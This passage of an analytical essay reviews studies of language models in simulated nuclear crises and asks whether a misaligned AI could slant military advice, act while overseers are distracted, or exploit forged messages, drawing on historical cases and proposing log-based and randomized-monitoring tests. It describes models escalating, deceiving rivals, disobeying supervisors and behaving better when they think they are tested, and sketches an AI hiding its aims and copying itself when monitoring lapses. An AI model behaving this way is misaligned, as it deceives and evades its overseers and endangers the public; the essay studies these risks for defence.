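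Even a slight slant could matter over a long crisis. Suppose a government makes ten decisions, each with a 10% chance of escalation. The chance that it escalates at least once is about 65%. If slanted advice raises the chance per decision to 15%, the chance of escalating at least once rises to about 80%.

Most experiments test something simpler than slanted advice, which is whether models choose to escalate in a simulated crisis.

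### How a language-model wargame works

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a single language model play eight invented countries, each with its own history and goals. On each simulated day, the model chose every country's actions from a menu of 27, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. A program then added a summary of the results to the next day's prompt. Each game lasted 14 days and began either in peacetime, after an invasion, or after a cyberattack. Because a model's answers vary at random, the researchers ran each version ten times.

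Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for a peace move to 60 for a nuclear attack. On this scale, 30 peace moves cancel out one nuclear attack, so an average can hide the event that matters most. Counting nuclear attacks separately is safer.

All five models, which are now obsolete, escalated early in the games, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4-Base was the worst. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, notes that it was the only one not trained with human feedback, a method that teaches a model to give answers people prefer.

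*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups often made similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected them. The models behaved much the same whether the prompt described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so they were poor stand-ins for real officials.

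### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation and predicted the rival's next move. They then announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

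In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side reached limited nuclear use or a higher step on the escalation scale. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These figures include two kinds of threat to destroy cities, because those threats rank higher on the scale than limited nuclear use. Payne records three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with an actual strike may be a little lower.

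Full-scale nuclear war happened three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a model's action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

The models also deceived each other. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, where nuclear threats begin, it went beyond its announcements 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of misalignment, because the models had to make a public announcement and a separate private choice, which invited bluffing. They also deceived a rival rather than the government they served, as a loyal general might.

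### Did the games invite escalation?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had taken the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but there was no penalty for civilian deaths. Some scenarios also had deadlines. In one, whoever held more territory after 15 turns won everything. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of those without one.

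In another scenario, each leader reads in its prompt that the other is about to launch a nuclear attack and that failing to strike first means "certain destruction", which works much like a forged warning. Gemini started a full-scale nuclear war on the fourth turn of one such game, after GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three times. In another game of this scenario, Claude noticed the mention of "significant gaps" in the intelligence in its briefing and began by sending its forces back to their starting positions.

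Models may also treat these exercises as fiction. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) presented a nuclear decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked about a strike directly. Nine models advised a country whose rival had no nuclear weapons. The prompt told them that their leaders expected to win, and a launch guaranteed victory. Five of the nine launched in most runs, even when their side would have won anyway. If they took the scenario for a board game, their choices may not show a willingness to kill. But a model could also mistake a real crisis for a game, especially if an official leaves out context to keep it secret.

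*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on many versions of 151 scenarios, with no opponent and no prize, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though it threatened to use them in 8–22% of its answers. The study did not put the same questions to people, so it does not show whether experts would have made fewer threats.

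GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | A long crisis against another model | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A crisis in which time is running out | Every game |
| Touchent | The last move of a game that a launch wins | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | A multiple-choice question with nothing to win | Under 2% of answers |

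### How easily the answers change

Much smaller changes can also alter a model's advice. When Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times, shuffling the options, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear policies.

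Language also affects escalation. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a follow-up with English prompts, it launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

In Chupilkin (2026), *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, 20 models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models when it was included.

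Elbaum and Panter reran a version of the game by Rivera and colleagues with one small model. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation cut the model's average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. However, a similarly short instruction could probably make a model more aggressive, so someone who could edit a military system's standing instructions might not need to tamper with the model.

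The tone of a model's advice can hide how aggressive the advice is. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as graduate students in four crisis exercises. The closest model made the same choice as the students 54% of the time in the first round, but no model exceeded 33% in the second. Both the students and the models chose harsher actions in the second round. The students escalated moderately, some models escalated more sharply, and ChatGPT changed relatively little. Yet all the models explained their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation, so an official who judged the advice by its tone might not notice that it had become more aggressive.

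### Would leaders listen?

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear launch, which would make these games unrealistic. It also doubts that leaders would follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. An American defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch.

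But leaders usually choose among options that other people have prepared. Jensen and colleagues point out that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but AI could still shape the assessments and options those humans see. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains power by convincing the people who still make the decisions that a threat is greater than it is. AI Frontiers itself notes that hurried leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous proposals came in the first days, and President Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them. In a faster crisis, an AI system that drafted the first list of options could have a lot of influence over the decision.

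AI models are already moving into such positions. Elon Musk's xAI has agreed to let the American military use its model Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The analyst in the Chinese ship incident needed no special authority to consult a chatbot. In Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), the nuclear policy researcher Tong Zhao warns that time pressure could increase reliance on AI. National security experts interviewed for OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) feared that AI would shorten the time for decisions and remove human judgment from them.

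### Do people follow the advice?

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes two experiments in which volunteers decided whether the people in a simulated drone strike were enemies or civilians. A robot adviser randomly disagreed with some of their answers. In most of those cases the volunteers changed their minds, even though their first answers had usually been right.

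Experience with AI may help people judge when to trust its advice, though a little experience may be worse than none. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly too suspicious of it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

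These volunteers were not officers, but soldiers have also trusted machines too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen in the jet. A Pentagon review found that the army had trained Patriot crews to trust the system's software.

The crew had only moments to decide about a single aircraft. A president considering war would normally have more time and many advisers, so the evidence is more relevant to the people below the president, who have less time for each question and decide what the president sees. In the study by Herdağdelen and colleagues, the AI likewise influenced analysts' technical choices more than their final recommendation.

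### A habit or a hidden aim?

A model might recommend force out of habit, without aiming to cause a war. Payne suggests that models may treat small nuclear weapons as usable because they learned from Cold War strategists who did. A model with a hidden aim would recommend force because it expected to gain from the fighting. Either model could do the same damage in a crisis, but a habit should be easier to correct because the model has no reason to conceal it.

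Officials could look for the difference in logs of the system's advice. If an honest system recommended force in 20% of cases and a slanted one in 30%, they would need about 290 comparable answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few crises would produce that many, so officials would have to save the questions and put them to the system again.

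They could then change one fact at a time, as Chupilkin did, to see which changes affect the answer. For example, they could swap the two countries' names, or say that the advice is for a training exercise instead of the president. A model that escalates out of simple habit should do so in exercises as well as in real crises. A system that aimed to bring about a particular war would probably push hardest when the crisis involved the intended rival, an influential person would read the advice, and nobody seemed to be checking.

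None of these signs would be proof. The models in the benchmark favoured nuclear options more for some countries than others, and Chupilkin's models became more peaceful when told about a test, but neither study found a hidden aim. Disobedience would be more worrying. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 models tested disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. Even so, a model might launch a strike only as a way to complete its task.

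A capable AI that was plotting might also recognise the repeated questions as a test and answer them innocently. Reviewers could get around this by giving the original files to other companies' models and comparing their advice with what the system said during the crisis. The comparison would miss any tendency that all the models shared, and Solopova and colleagues found that models agreed with each other slightly more than with people. The logs would also have to include everything the system read, so that reviewers could spot omissions.

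## Do emergencies give hostile actors an opening?

An AI system could wait for people to start a war and then act while they were busy, rather than slanting its advice. This assumes that an emergency leaves less attention, staff and scrutiny for everything else. Nobody has tested the idea on an AI system in a real emergency, but researchers have measured what people do when others are distracted. Their results suggest that the best openings come when a distraction is predictable or when officials drop checks.

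### Busy news days

In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day a student near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. It had given relief to the victims of a similar storm about a year earlier, which had made the news.

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg looked for this pattern in about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They used the Olympics as a test because the Games fill the news but don't affect how much help disaster victims need. A disaster during the Games was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the evening news and 6 points less likely to receive American relief. These are large drops, since only about 10% of all disasters made the news and 20% received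 relief.

The effect was concentrated in borderline cases. For disasters that networks would cover only on a quiet news day, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Across all disasters, the average effect was probably no more than 16 points, because the worst disasters get relief whatever else is on television.

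This study shows that distraction matters but not that anyone exploits it, because nobody chooses when a flood happens. In *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015) looked for deliberate timing in Israeli and Palestinian attacks between 2000 and 2011. For each day, they added up the time that American evening news programmes gave to their top three stories unrelated to Israel or Palestine. They also identified 159 days on which predictable events, such as American elections and the football World Cup, were likely to fill the news.

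Israeli forces carried out a deadly attack on 38.7% of ordinary days and about 53% of days with such events. The gap was still 11 percentage points after adjusting for the season, the year and recent Palestinian attacks. Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern.

Several details suggest that Israel chose the timing. Attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians, were linked to busy news days, but attacks with light weapons were not. Nor were targeted killings of militant leaders, which are hard to postpone. Unpredictable disasters in the United States had no detectable effect on attacks. In 2002 Moshe Ya'alon, who was about to take command of Israel's armed forces, said the military scheduled helicopter operations after dark to make them harder to photograph. The data can't show whether Israel carried out extra attacks on busy days or just moved them from quieter ones.

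American presidents seem to do something similar with executive orders, which let them act without a vote in Congress. *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2019) examines orders signed between 1979 and 2016. When the other party controlled Congress, the president was 2.3 percentage points more likely to sign an order, from a base of 10%, if the next day had five more minutes of competing news. This link did not appear when the president's own party controlled Congress, or for routine orders. Predictable news again accounted for the effect, while earthquakes, terrorist attacks and mass shootings made no difference.

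Many wars and emergencies begin as surprises, and these governments did not exploit those surprises. Exploiting a surprise requires a ready plan and the freedom to act on it at once. Jo Moore, a British government adviser, did react within hours of the attacks on 11 September 2001, in a memo that called it "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". The memo was leaked, and Moore had to apologise. An AI system with a finished plan would not need to persuade colleagues, so it might exploit surprises better than a government can. It could also wait a few days before acting, since a war that begins as a surprise may last for months.

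### Fraud and ransomware

Presidents and armies were trying to limit publicity for things they did openly. A misaligned AI would have to hide its actions from security staff, who keep watching networks during an election. Criminals are a closer analogy because they also have to get past people whose job is to stop them.

*Unemployment Insurance*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's spending watchdog, estimates that fraud took $100–135 billion of American unemployment benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic, or 11–15% of the total paid. According to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), the Labor Department replied that the method probably overestimated fraud, but accepted that fraud was widespread early on. Without a comparable rate from before the pandemic, these figures can't show how much fraud the emergency added.

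The cause is clearer for loans to small businesses. The SBA Office of Inspector General's *Report 23-09* (2023) estimates that the Small Business Administration paid potentially fraudulent applicants more than $200 billion, at least 17% of the money in its two main pandemic programmes. The Inspector General found that the agency, in its rush to pay, had "weakened or removed" the controls that would have stopped many of them. Borrowers could vouch for the accuracy of their own applications, according to CBS News' *Small businesses got more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent COVID loans*. Good Morning America quoted the agency's reply that its controls had improved dramatically over time, with a stronger system in 2021.

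Fraud was therefore easiest in the first months, because officials had put speed ahead of checking. A defence ministry might do the same by waiving security tests to get an AI system into service before an offensive. That decision could help a misaligned system more than months of distraction among its overseers.

Ransomware attackers, who lock up a victim's files and demand payment, seem to prefer times when fewer people are watching. *Nowhere, man* (2026), by the security company Sophos, reports that attackers launched 88% of the ransomware in its cases outside business hours. Those hours make up about 70% of the week, so ransomware was about three times as likely in any given hour outside business hours as during them. Some of this difference may come from time zones rather than planning, since midnight for an American victim is morning for an attacker in Moscow.

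The evidence on weekends is mixed. Sophos found that ransomware attacks outside business hours were spread almost evenly over the seven days of the week. In Semperis' *2025 Ransomware Holiday Risk Report*, 52% of attacks fell on weekends or holidays, which make up about 31% of a typical American year. Sophos used cases its own teams had handled, while Semperis surveyed 1,500 professionals. Both companies sell protection against these attacks. Staffing certainly falls at these times. IAPP's *Thought for the week* reports that 78% of those surveyed cut their security teams by at least half.

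Defenders can also learn the pattern, so an opening that attackers use too often may close. After criminals hit a critical energy company, a meat producer and a software supplier on or just before holiday weekends in 2021, the FBI and CISA's *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* (2021) advised organisations to keep security staff on call and to search for intruders before the next such weekend.

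### Budapest and the Himalayas

Two famous cases seem to show governments using a crisis elsewhere as cover, but the dates fit that story poorly.

On 4 November 1956 Soviet tanks attacked Budapest to crush an uprising, while Britain, France and Israel were at war with Egypt over the Suez Canal. The Soviet Union did not choose the timing of the uprising, which began on 23 October, before the fighting in Egypt. On 30 October the Soviet leaders agreed to withdraw their troops and negotiate, but they reversed that decision the next day. By then Israel had invaded Egypt, and Britain and France had issued an ultimatum.

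Suez may well have influenced the reversal, but notes of the meeting don't suggest that the Soviet leaders saw it mainly as a distraction. Nikita Khrushchev argued that leaving Hungary would look weak and that the Western powers would then add Hungary to Egypt. The Soviet leaders also feared that the revolt would spread, and a crowd in Budapest had just killed members of the secret police. Suez divided the Western allies and made it harder for them to condemn an invasion, but US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had already said publicly on 27 October that the United States did not see countries such as Hungary as potential military allies. The Soviet Union would probably have faced little military risk even without Suez.

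China's attack on India in 1962 was probably not timed to exploit the Cuban missile crisis, although the timing looks even more deliberate. The attack began on 20 October, two days before President Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. But China's leaders had decided in principle to attack by early October, after months of clashes on the disputed border, and winter was about to close the mountain passes. Even if they knew about the missiles, which is uncertain, they could not have known when Kennedy would discover or announce them.

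China still benefited from the coincidence. John Kenneth Galbraith, the American ambassador in Delhi, wrote in his diary that he had gone a week without guidance from Washington. The Soviet Union, which wanted Chinese support over Cuba, briefly leaned towards China. But China paused its main offensive in late October, when the Cuban crisis was at its worst, and resumed it in mid-November, when American weapons were already reaching India. If China had been relying on the distraction, it would have had good reason to press its offensive in late October instead of waiting.

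Some attacks will coincide with emergencies by chance. If major crises hold the world's attention for eight weeks a year, about 15% of unrelated attacks will begin during one. Historians remember those attacks and have less reason to notice the ones that began in a quiet week.

### What people watch more closely

Emergencies also make people more careful. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States put its nuclear bombers on their highest alert of the Cold War. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American cybersecurity agency CISA urged companies to report suspicious activity they might normally have ignored. The table roughly estimates how vigilance might change. Apart from the rows on payments and news, the estimates are mostly judgement.

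| Kind of vigilance | First days of an emergency | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the enemy's forces | Rises sharply | Stays high while the danger lasts |
| Guarding military networks and buildings | Rises | Slips as staff tire |
| Checking payments and purchases | Falls | Partly recovers |
| News coverage of unrelated matters | Falls | Recovers as the emergency becomes familiar |
| Testing and auditing AI systems | Probably falls | Recovers if an error embarrasses somebody |

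Officials increase their vigilance most against the attacks they expect, so a war is a bad time for an AI system to break into a military network, even if the enemy gets the blame. A system that already had the access it needed would be in a better position, because defenders would be watching for outside intruders. It could use its ordinary permissions to read more files than its task required, or to start a few extra copies of itself among thousands of legitimate ones.

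### AI in a conflict zone

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) is the most direct discussion of how war might affect control over AI. Kempkey and colleagues argue that civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts smaller than great-power wars could make a loss of control over AI more likely or more harmful. Armies under pressure might deploy AI systems before anyone has tested them properly. Governments short of officials might then give those systems more information and more freedom to act.

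Conflict could also make it harder to stop an AI system that went wrong. Kempkey and colleagues identify three problems. Regulators may lack reliable information about what is happening in a war zone. If they notice something, they may be unable to tell whether an AI system caused it. Even when they know, there may be nobody with the legal authority, physical access or security to inspect the machines or shut them down.

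Small declines at each stage would compound. If officials had an 80% chance of success at each of the three stages, they would stop the system about half the time. If war cut each chance to 60%, that would fall to about a fifth. These numbers are invented. Kempkey and colleagues deliberately give none for this argument, which they call the most speculative of their three.

Kempkey and colleagues also give reasons to doubt this argument. Commanders may prefer predictable weapons when a failure could lose a battle. Satellite images and AI monitoring could make war zones easier to observe, and AI might strengthen a weak government's administration. The argument also assumes that the countries and groups fighting these wars will get highly capable AI. Kempkey and colleagues do not claim that a system would deliberately wait for a war.

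A system that did want to wait for a war would not have to wait long. The paper cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since 1946. But a civil war in Sudan does little to distract engineers in California. To benefit from that war, a system would need to run on computers in Sudan, and places where inspectors can't go often lack reliable electricity and advanced chips. The 2026 war in the Gulf was unusual because it reached large modern data centres.

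### How could anyone tell?

A single suspicious date would prove very little. The unauthorised activity in the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise began on a Saturday, which fits the idea that attackers prefer weekends. But people had set up the exercise, and there is no public evidence that the agents considered the day of the week. A system might also work at odd hours for an innocent reason, such as moving large files at night because the network is quieter.

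Counting incidents could mislead in the other direction. If a company catches half as many violations when its security team is short of staff, a system that breaks the rules at a constant rate will seem to behave better then. Reviewers would have to go back through the logs from busy and quiet periods with equal care and compare violations per task instead of totals.

A developer could avoid most of these problems with an experiment that randomly varied how closely people monitored a system and, separately, what the system read about that monitoring. For example, the system might see a staff calendar saying that the security team was away. If violations rose only when the system had read about a gap in monitoring, real or not, it would seem to be responding to its beliefs about monitoring. If they rose during gaps it had no way of knowing about, the cause must be something else, such as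 a heavier workload. Durante and Zhuravskaya used similar reasoning when they compared elections with unexpected disasters.

If a system broke the rules in 1% of tasks when it was closely watched and 2% when it believed nobody was looking, the developer would need about 2,300 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is manageable for a system that handles thousands of tasks a day. The main weakness is that a capable system might suspect that the calendar was bait and behave better. Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it said that Anthropic's blackmail scenario was a test.

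Such an experiment would show that a system behaves worse when its inputs suggest nobody is watching, but not that it waits for an emergency. The strongest evidence of waiting would be a delay that left the system worse off. For example, logs might show that it prepared to copy itself in March, passed up several easy chances while monitoring was strong, checked the staff calendar repeatedly, and acted in June on the first night of a war.

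## Can leaders verify a message before they act on it?

Confirming who sent a message does not confirm that it is true, because a genuine official can pass on a false report. On 1 December 2008 Gaitri Kumar, a senior official in India's foreign ministry, told American diplomats that her minister, Pranab Mukherjee, had telephoned Pakistan's president. Mukherjee had made no such call. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, which draws on a leaked embassy cable, reports the American ambassador's guess that Mukherjee's office had prepared notes in case the president rang, and that Kumar had probably assumed the two men then spoke.

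On the evening of 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen began attacking Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with military action. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn found that, because of the tension, Zardari's staff had skipped the usual checks, which were to take down the number and the message, consult the foreign ministry and the diplomatic mission, and call back. Pakistan's air force went to its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition. A security official talked of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. A diplomat confirmed Dawn's account to Reuters, whose story RFE/RL carried.

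The deception lasted about a day. Pakistani officials called Washington, and US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice rang the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night. He denied threatening anyone and said he had spoken only to Pakistan's foreign minister, who was visiting Delhi. The minister then publicly confirmed that their conversation had been cordial. Most of the truthful denials of forged documents achieved little, but a member of the deceived government gave this one some support. The impostor had also tried to reach Rice, but American checks stopped the call.

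Pakistan's information minister insisted that the call came from "a verified official phone number" of the Indian ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). But callers can falsify the number that appears on a screen. A year later Dawn identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant who had reportedly used a mobile phone in his prison cell in Karachi. If so, this is one of the closest human parallels to an AI system provoking a war without troops of its own. The caller had unusually good timing, though, because India had just suffered a real attack, and the call still led to an alert but not a war.

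### Impostors since 2008

Hoax calls like the one to Zardari have succeeded repeatedly. *Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022) lists about 20 to leaders and other senior figures since 2003, and attributes their success mostly to poor procedure. A fake request also looks a little more official each time an office forwards it. In March 2022 someone claiming to be an aide at the Ukrainian embassy emailed a British government department. The department forwarded the email to the Ministry of Defence, and the defence secretary ended up talking to someone posing as the Ukrainian prime minister.

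AI can now imitate an official's voice. In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name of the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them, according to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The State Department thought the aim was probably to get information or access to accounts, and it warned all its embassies on 3 July. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) quotes an official who called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". Nobody has said publicly how the department found out about them.

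An impersonation in 2026 was more successful. Two Russian pranksters known as Vovan and Lexus spent 17 minutes on a video call with three of OpenAI's senior national security staff, two of whom had held high posts at the Pentagon. One of the pranksters posed as Rustem Umerov, the head of Ukraine's foreign intelligence service. *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters Into Thinking They Were Speaking to Ukrainian Official* (Biddle, 2026) describes a candid conversation about military AI for Ukraine. *OpenAI Leadership Gets Fooled by Pranksters Pretending to be Ukrainian Officials* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that, according to one of the pranksters, a real Ukrainian official in San Francisco had arranged the meeting for them. If that is true, checking the go-between's identity would only have made the call more convincing. OpenAI later investigated with help from the authorities and concluded that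 the call was a prank, but the pranksters had already recorded it.

Criminals use the same methods for money. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a Zoom call in which a fake prime minister of Singapore helped to cheat a man out of US$3.8 million. In Mexico, arrests stopped an alleged scheme that used cloned voices to extort judges, governors and presidential staff (Jamaica Observer, *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices*, 2026). People do act on these calls, but paying a swindler is a much smaller step than ordering an attack.

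### The right office with the wrong message

At 8:07 am on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent an alert to phones across the state, warning of an incoming ballistic missile and stating that this was not a drill. The alert was authentic, since it came from the right office over the right system, but it was false. An employee had mistaken an unannounced drill for a real attack, and the software let one person send the alert alone.

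Within a few minutes the agency had confirmed with the military that there was no missile. The correction still took 38 minutes to reach people's phones, largely because nobody had written one in advance. The governor also knew within minutes, but later admitted that he couldn't tweet the news at once because he had forgotten his password. Discovering a deception quickly would likewise help little if the government were slow to tell the public. After the false alert, the agency began to require two people for each alert and prepared a cancellation message. NTI's *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands* argues that social media platforms should plan for such false alerts too.

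### How launch orders work

Nuclear-armed states take far more trouble over authentication. An American president who wants to launch missiles first reads out a code from a card to prove their identity to officers at a command centre. The officers send a short coded order to the launch crews. Each crew compares it with sealed codes from a safe that neither of its two members can open alone. Both members must then turn their keys at the same moment, and a second crew at another site must normally do the same.

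The two-person rule protects against one deranged or bribed officer, but it does not apply to the president, who needs nobody's agreement to order a launch. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. Launch crews also cannot tell whether the reason for an order is true. An adversary with valid codes could forge an order, as U3 does in Clymer's story, but an adversary that deceived the president into giving one would not need the codes.

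Having two people check a warning also helps less if they rely on the same evidence. Suppose each of two officers would notice 80% of false warnings. If they work from separate sources and their mistakes are independent, 4% of false warnings get past both. If they read the same AI-written summary and make the same mistakes, 20% do.

### How hotlines work

A hotline at least lets a leader ask the other side what is happening. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), signed eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The link carried only written messages at first, and presidents had used it more than 15 times by 1990, according to The Moscow Times (2013). The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a back-up radio link through Tangier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*.

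Using written messages on the US-Soviet hotline let translators work carefully, gave both governments an exact record, and left no voice to mishear or imitate. The cipher machines came from Norway, which both sides apparently regarded as neutral, according to Crypto Museum. Each government delivered the key tapes for its own messages through its embassy in the other's capital, so someone who only tapped the cable could not read or forge messages. The 1984 *Agreement to Expand US-USSR Comm Link* added fax machines, which could send maps and charts.

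The hotline between Washington and Moscow worked best when the side receiving a message could check it. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in the Mediterranean, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet vessels were following the American fleet, so their crews could check what the aircraft were doing.

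The United States and Russia exchange many of their routine notices, such as those about planned missile tests, through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988. Satellites can then confirm that a launch matches its notice. In November 2024, Russia used this channel to warn the United States shortly before it fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. A notice also has to reach the people watching the radar. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the radar crews never heard about it, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin.

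The generals who direct India's and Pakistan's military operations have a hotline. On the afternoon of 10 May 2025, after four days of fighting, Pakistan's general called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing at five o'clock Indian time. Their offices normally talk every week, so an impostor would have had a harder time than the one who rang Zardari. American and other diplomats had also been pressing both governments, so the hotline did not produce the ceasefire by itself. Each side accused the other of breaking the ceasefire that evening.

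### Nobody picks up

The Indian general also said he had tried to talk to his counterpart on 7 May, after India's first strikes, and that Pakistan had refused. China declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Sometimes neither side calls, as when India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan in March 2022 and took two days to admit it.

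*Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* (Wehsener and Mishra, 2023) reports on a workshop in London with participants from countries including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. Several thought hotlines are most useful while a government is still undecided about war, because one that has already decided will not give away its plans. Some participants suspected that certain states don't want open channels, because the risk of war gives them leverage. Informal contacts matter too, but officials often make them through apps such as WhatsApp and Signal on personal phones, and a hacker who controls the phone can read the messages even if they are well encrypted.

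When a communication line goes silent, it is hard to tell why. In a 2026 exercise in Geneva, players led four fictional nuclear-armed countries through a crisis in which undersea cables failed, followed by other systems. The players increasingly struggled to tell deliberate deception from technical faults, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026). They turned to social media and public speeches instead, but these raised new doubts. An attacker might do more harm by cutting a hotline at the right moment than by sending a false message over it.

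### Newer proposals

CATALINK is a proposed last-resort link between the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. No such shared network exists, and the Institute for Security and Technology points out that some pairs of nuclear-armed states have no direct line. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) describes a design in which each leader would have a simple messaging device, the Puck. Anyone could inspect its hardware and software, and governments that distrusted it could make their own. Users would exchange encryption keys in person before any crisis, and a network of many relays would carry the messages if ordinary systems failed. Operators would prove their identity with a password and a physical key, and could send a distress code if someone had compromised the system.

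As of March 2026, CATALINK was still a blueprint. Sending and reading one message would take about ten minutes at best, so a question and its answer would take about 20. Schelling's vulnerable missile force would have to launch within 15. Both sides could shorten the exchange by agreeing on messages and translating them beforehand.

C2PA, a technical standard from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record to pictures, sound and video, showing where a file came from and how it has changed. If somebody alters the file without updating the record, the two no longer match. A missing record proves little, because most genuine footage has none and many websites remove the records. A valid record can also mislead. In 2025 a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture, and Nikon had to revoke its certificates.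 Even a camera that works correctly can sign a photograph of a staged scene. The standard might help an innocent government more than it hinders a forger, since signed footage is harder to dismiss as fake.

Call-back rules are much simpler. The person who receives an alarming call hangs up and rings the supposed caller on a number already on file. Dawn's account of Pakistan's procedure mentions calling back "on the given number", which would be a mistake if the impostor had supplied that number. More seriously, the rule works only for messages addressed to the person checking them. If a government intercepts what looks like an enemy's order to attack, it can't ring the enemy general to ask whether he sent it. He would deny it either way, and would learn that somebody was reading his messages.

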